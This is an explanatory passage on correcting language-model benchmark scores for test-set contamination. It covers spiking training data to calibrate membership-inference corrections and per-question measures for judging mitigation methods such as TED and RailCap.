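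The formula also assumes independence: leaked questions are no easier or harder than the rest, and recall doesn't depend on difficulty. In *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) used the Hubble models to assemble thousands of simulated MMLU tests, each with 500 questions, of which 30% had leaked. When the leaked questions were a random selection with at least 64 copies each, the score was about 13 points too high. It was only 0.5 points too high when the leaked questions were easy, because the model would have answered nearly all of them correctly anyway. When they were hard, the error was 29 points, close to the maximum of 30.

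### Using the spike to correct the score

Wei, Li and colleagues propose that developers spike their own training data so that they can correct scores later. Their best method works like this:

1. Before training, the developer inserts some test questions a known number of times and keeps others out.
2. After training, the developer calculates a membership inference score for each of these questions and works out how high scores translate into a probability that a question leaked.
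3. A second model, here Qwen3 8B, helps to estimate the chance that the main model would have answered each question correctly without a leak. The developer calibrates this estimate on questions that did not leak.
4. Each benchmark question then counts as a mixture of the actual result and the estimate:

corrected mark = P(leaked) × P(correct without leak) + P(not leaked) × actual mark

Suppose the model answers a question correctly, but there is a 90% chance that the question leaked and a 40% chance that the model could have solved it unaided. The question then counts as 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.46 instead of 1.

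This correction varies by question, unlike a fixed subtraction. The table gives the typical error in points on the simulated MMLU tests. "Dropping" means giving less weight to questions that probably leaked, without estimating how the model would have done on them.

| Leaked questions | No correction | Dropping | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 1 copy | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Random, 16 copies | 6.4 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
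| Random, 64 or 256 copies | 13.1 | 6.4 | 1.8 |
| Easy, 64 or 256 copies | 0.5 | 7.5 | 11.2 |
| Medium, 64 or 256 copies | 10.3 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Hard, 64 or 256 copies | 29.2 | 22.3 | 15.4 |

The method removes most of the inflation from heavy random leaks, but it makes the score slightly less accurate when only a single copy leaks, because the membership scores can barely detect so light a leak. The row for easy questions is the most troubling, since the uncorrected score was almost right and the correction created an error of 11 points. This resembles the lead measurements in which chemists subtracted a blank that had already canceled out. A developer who doesn't know which kind of question leaked can't tell whether the correction will help.

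A spike of about ten questions was enough to calibrate the membership scores, and a calibration based on Wikipedia passages often worked for benchmarks too. Estimating how the model would have done without the leak took several hundred questions. All the leaks in these simulations were exact copies, so the errors for paraphrased leaks are unknown and could be larger. The method also needs the developer's cooperation, because an outside auditor can't add anything to the training data.

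### When only the average is right

Another approach, called mitigation, changes how the contaminated model answers instead of adjusting its score. One method, TED, asks the model the same question many times and discards answers too similar to its most likely one, which may be memorized. Chai and colleagues tried it on their contaminated Mistral model, and it cut the score on leaked MMLU questions from 89% to 22%. A clean version scored 45%, so the correction overshot by 23 points, about as much as a moderate leak would inflate a score. On TruthfulQA, it left the model at 54%, well above the clean version's 29%.

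Researchers usually judge mitigation by how close the contaminated model's average score comes to that of a clean model. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* argues that even a perfect match can be meaningless. Suppose a clean model has a 50% chance of solving each question, while the contaminated model, after mitigation, has a 90% chance on half of them and a 10% chance on the other half. Both models average 50%, but they behave differently on every question.

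The paper therefore takes the absolute difference for each question before averaging, which gives 40 points in this example. This average can still hide large errors when the clean model is weak. If the clean model solves 10 questions 80% of the time and never solves the other 90, a mitigation method that makes the model fail every question is off by 80 points on the 10 and by 0 on the 90, for an average error of only 8 points. To prevent this, the paper groups questions by how often the clean model solves them and gives each group equal weight, which raises the error to (0 + 80)/2, or 40 points. By this stricter measure, earlier mitigation methods restored much less of the clean behavior than their average scores had suggested.

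The paper's method, RailCap, checks during generation whether the model has returned to its most likely answer. If so, RailCap lowers the probability of the next token in that answer to match that of the second most likely token. RailCap had the lowest error of the methods compared, although the same team designed both the method and the measure.

Even an evaluator who needs only one overall score can't always rely on errors cancelling, because the cancellation depends on the mix of questions. A method that gets the average right on one benchmark may get it wrong on the next. Checking individual questions also requires a clean version of the model, and an evaluator who had one could report its score instead.
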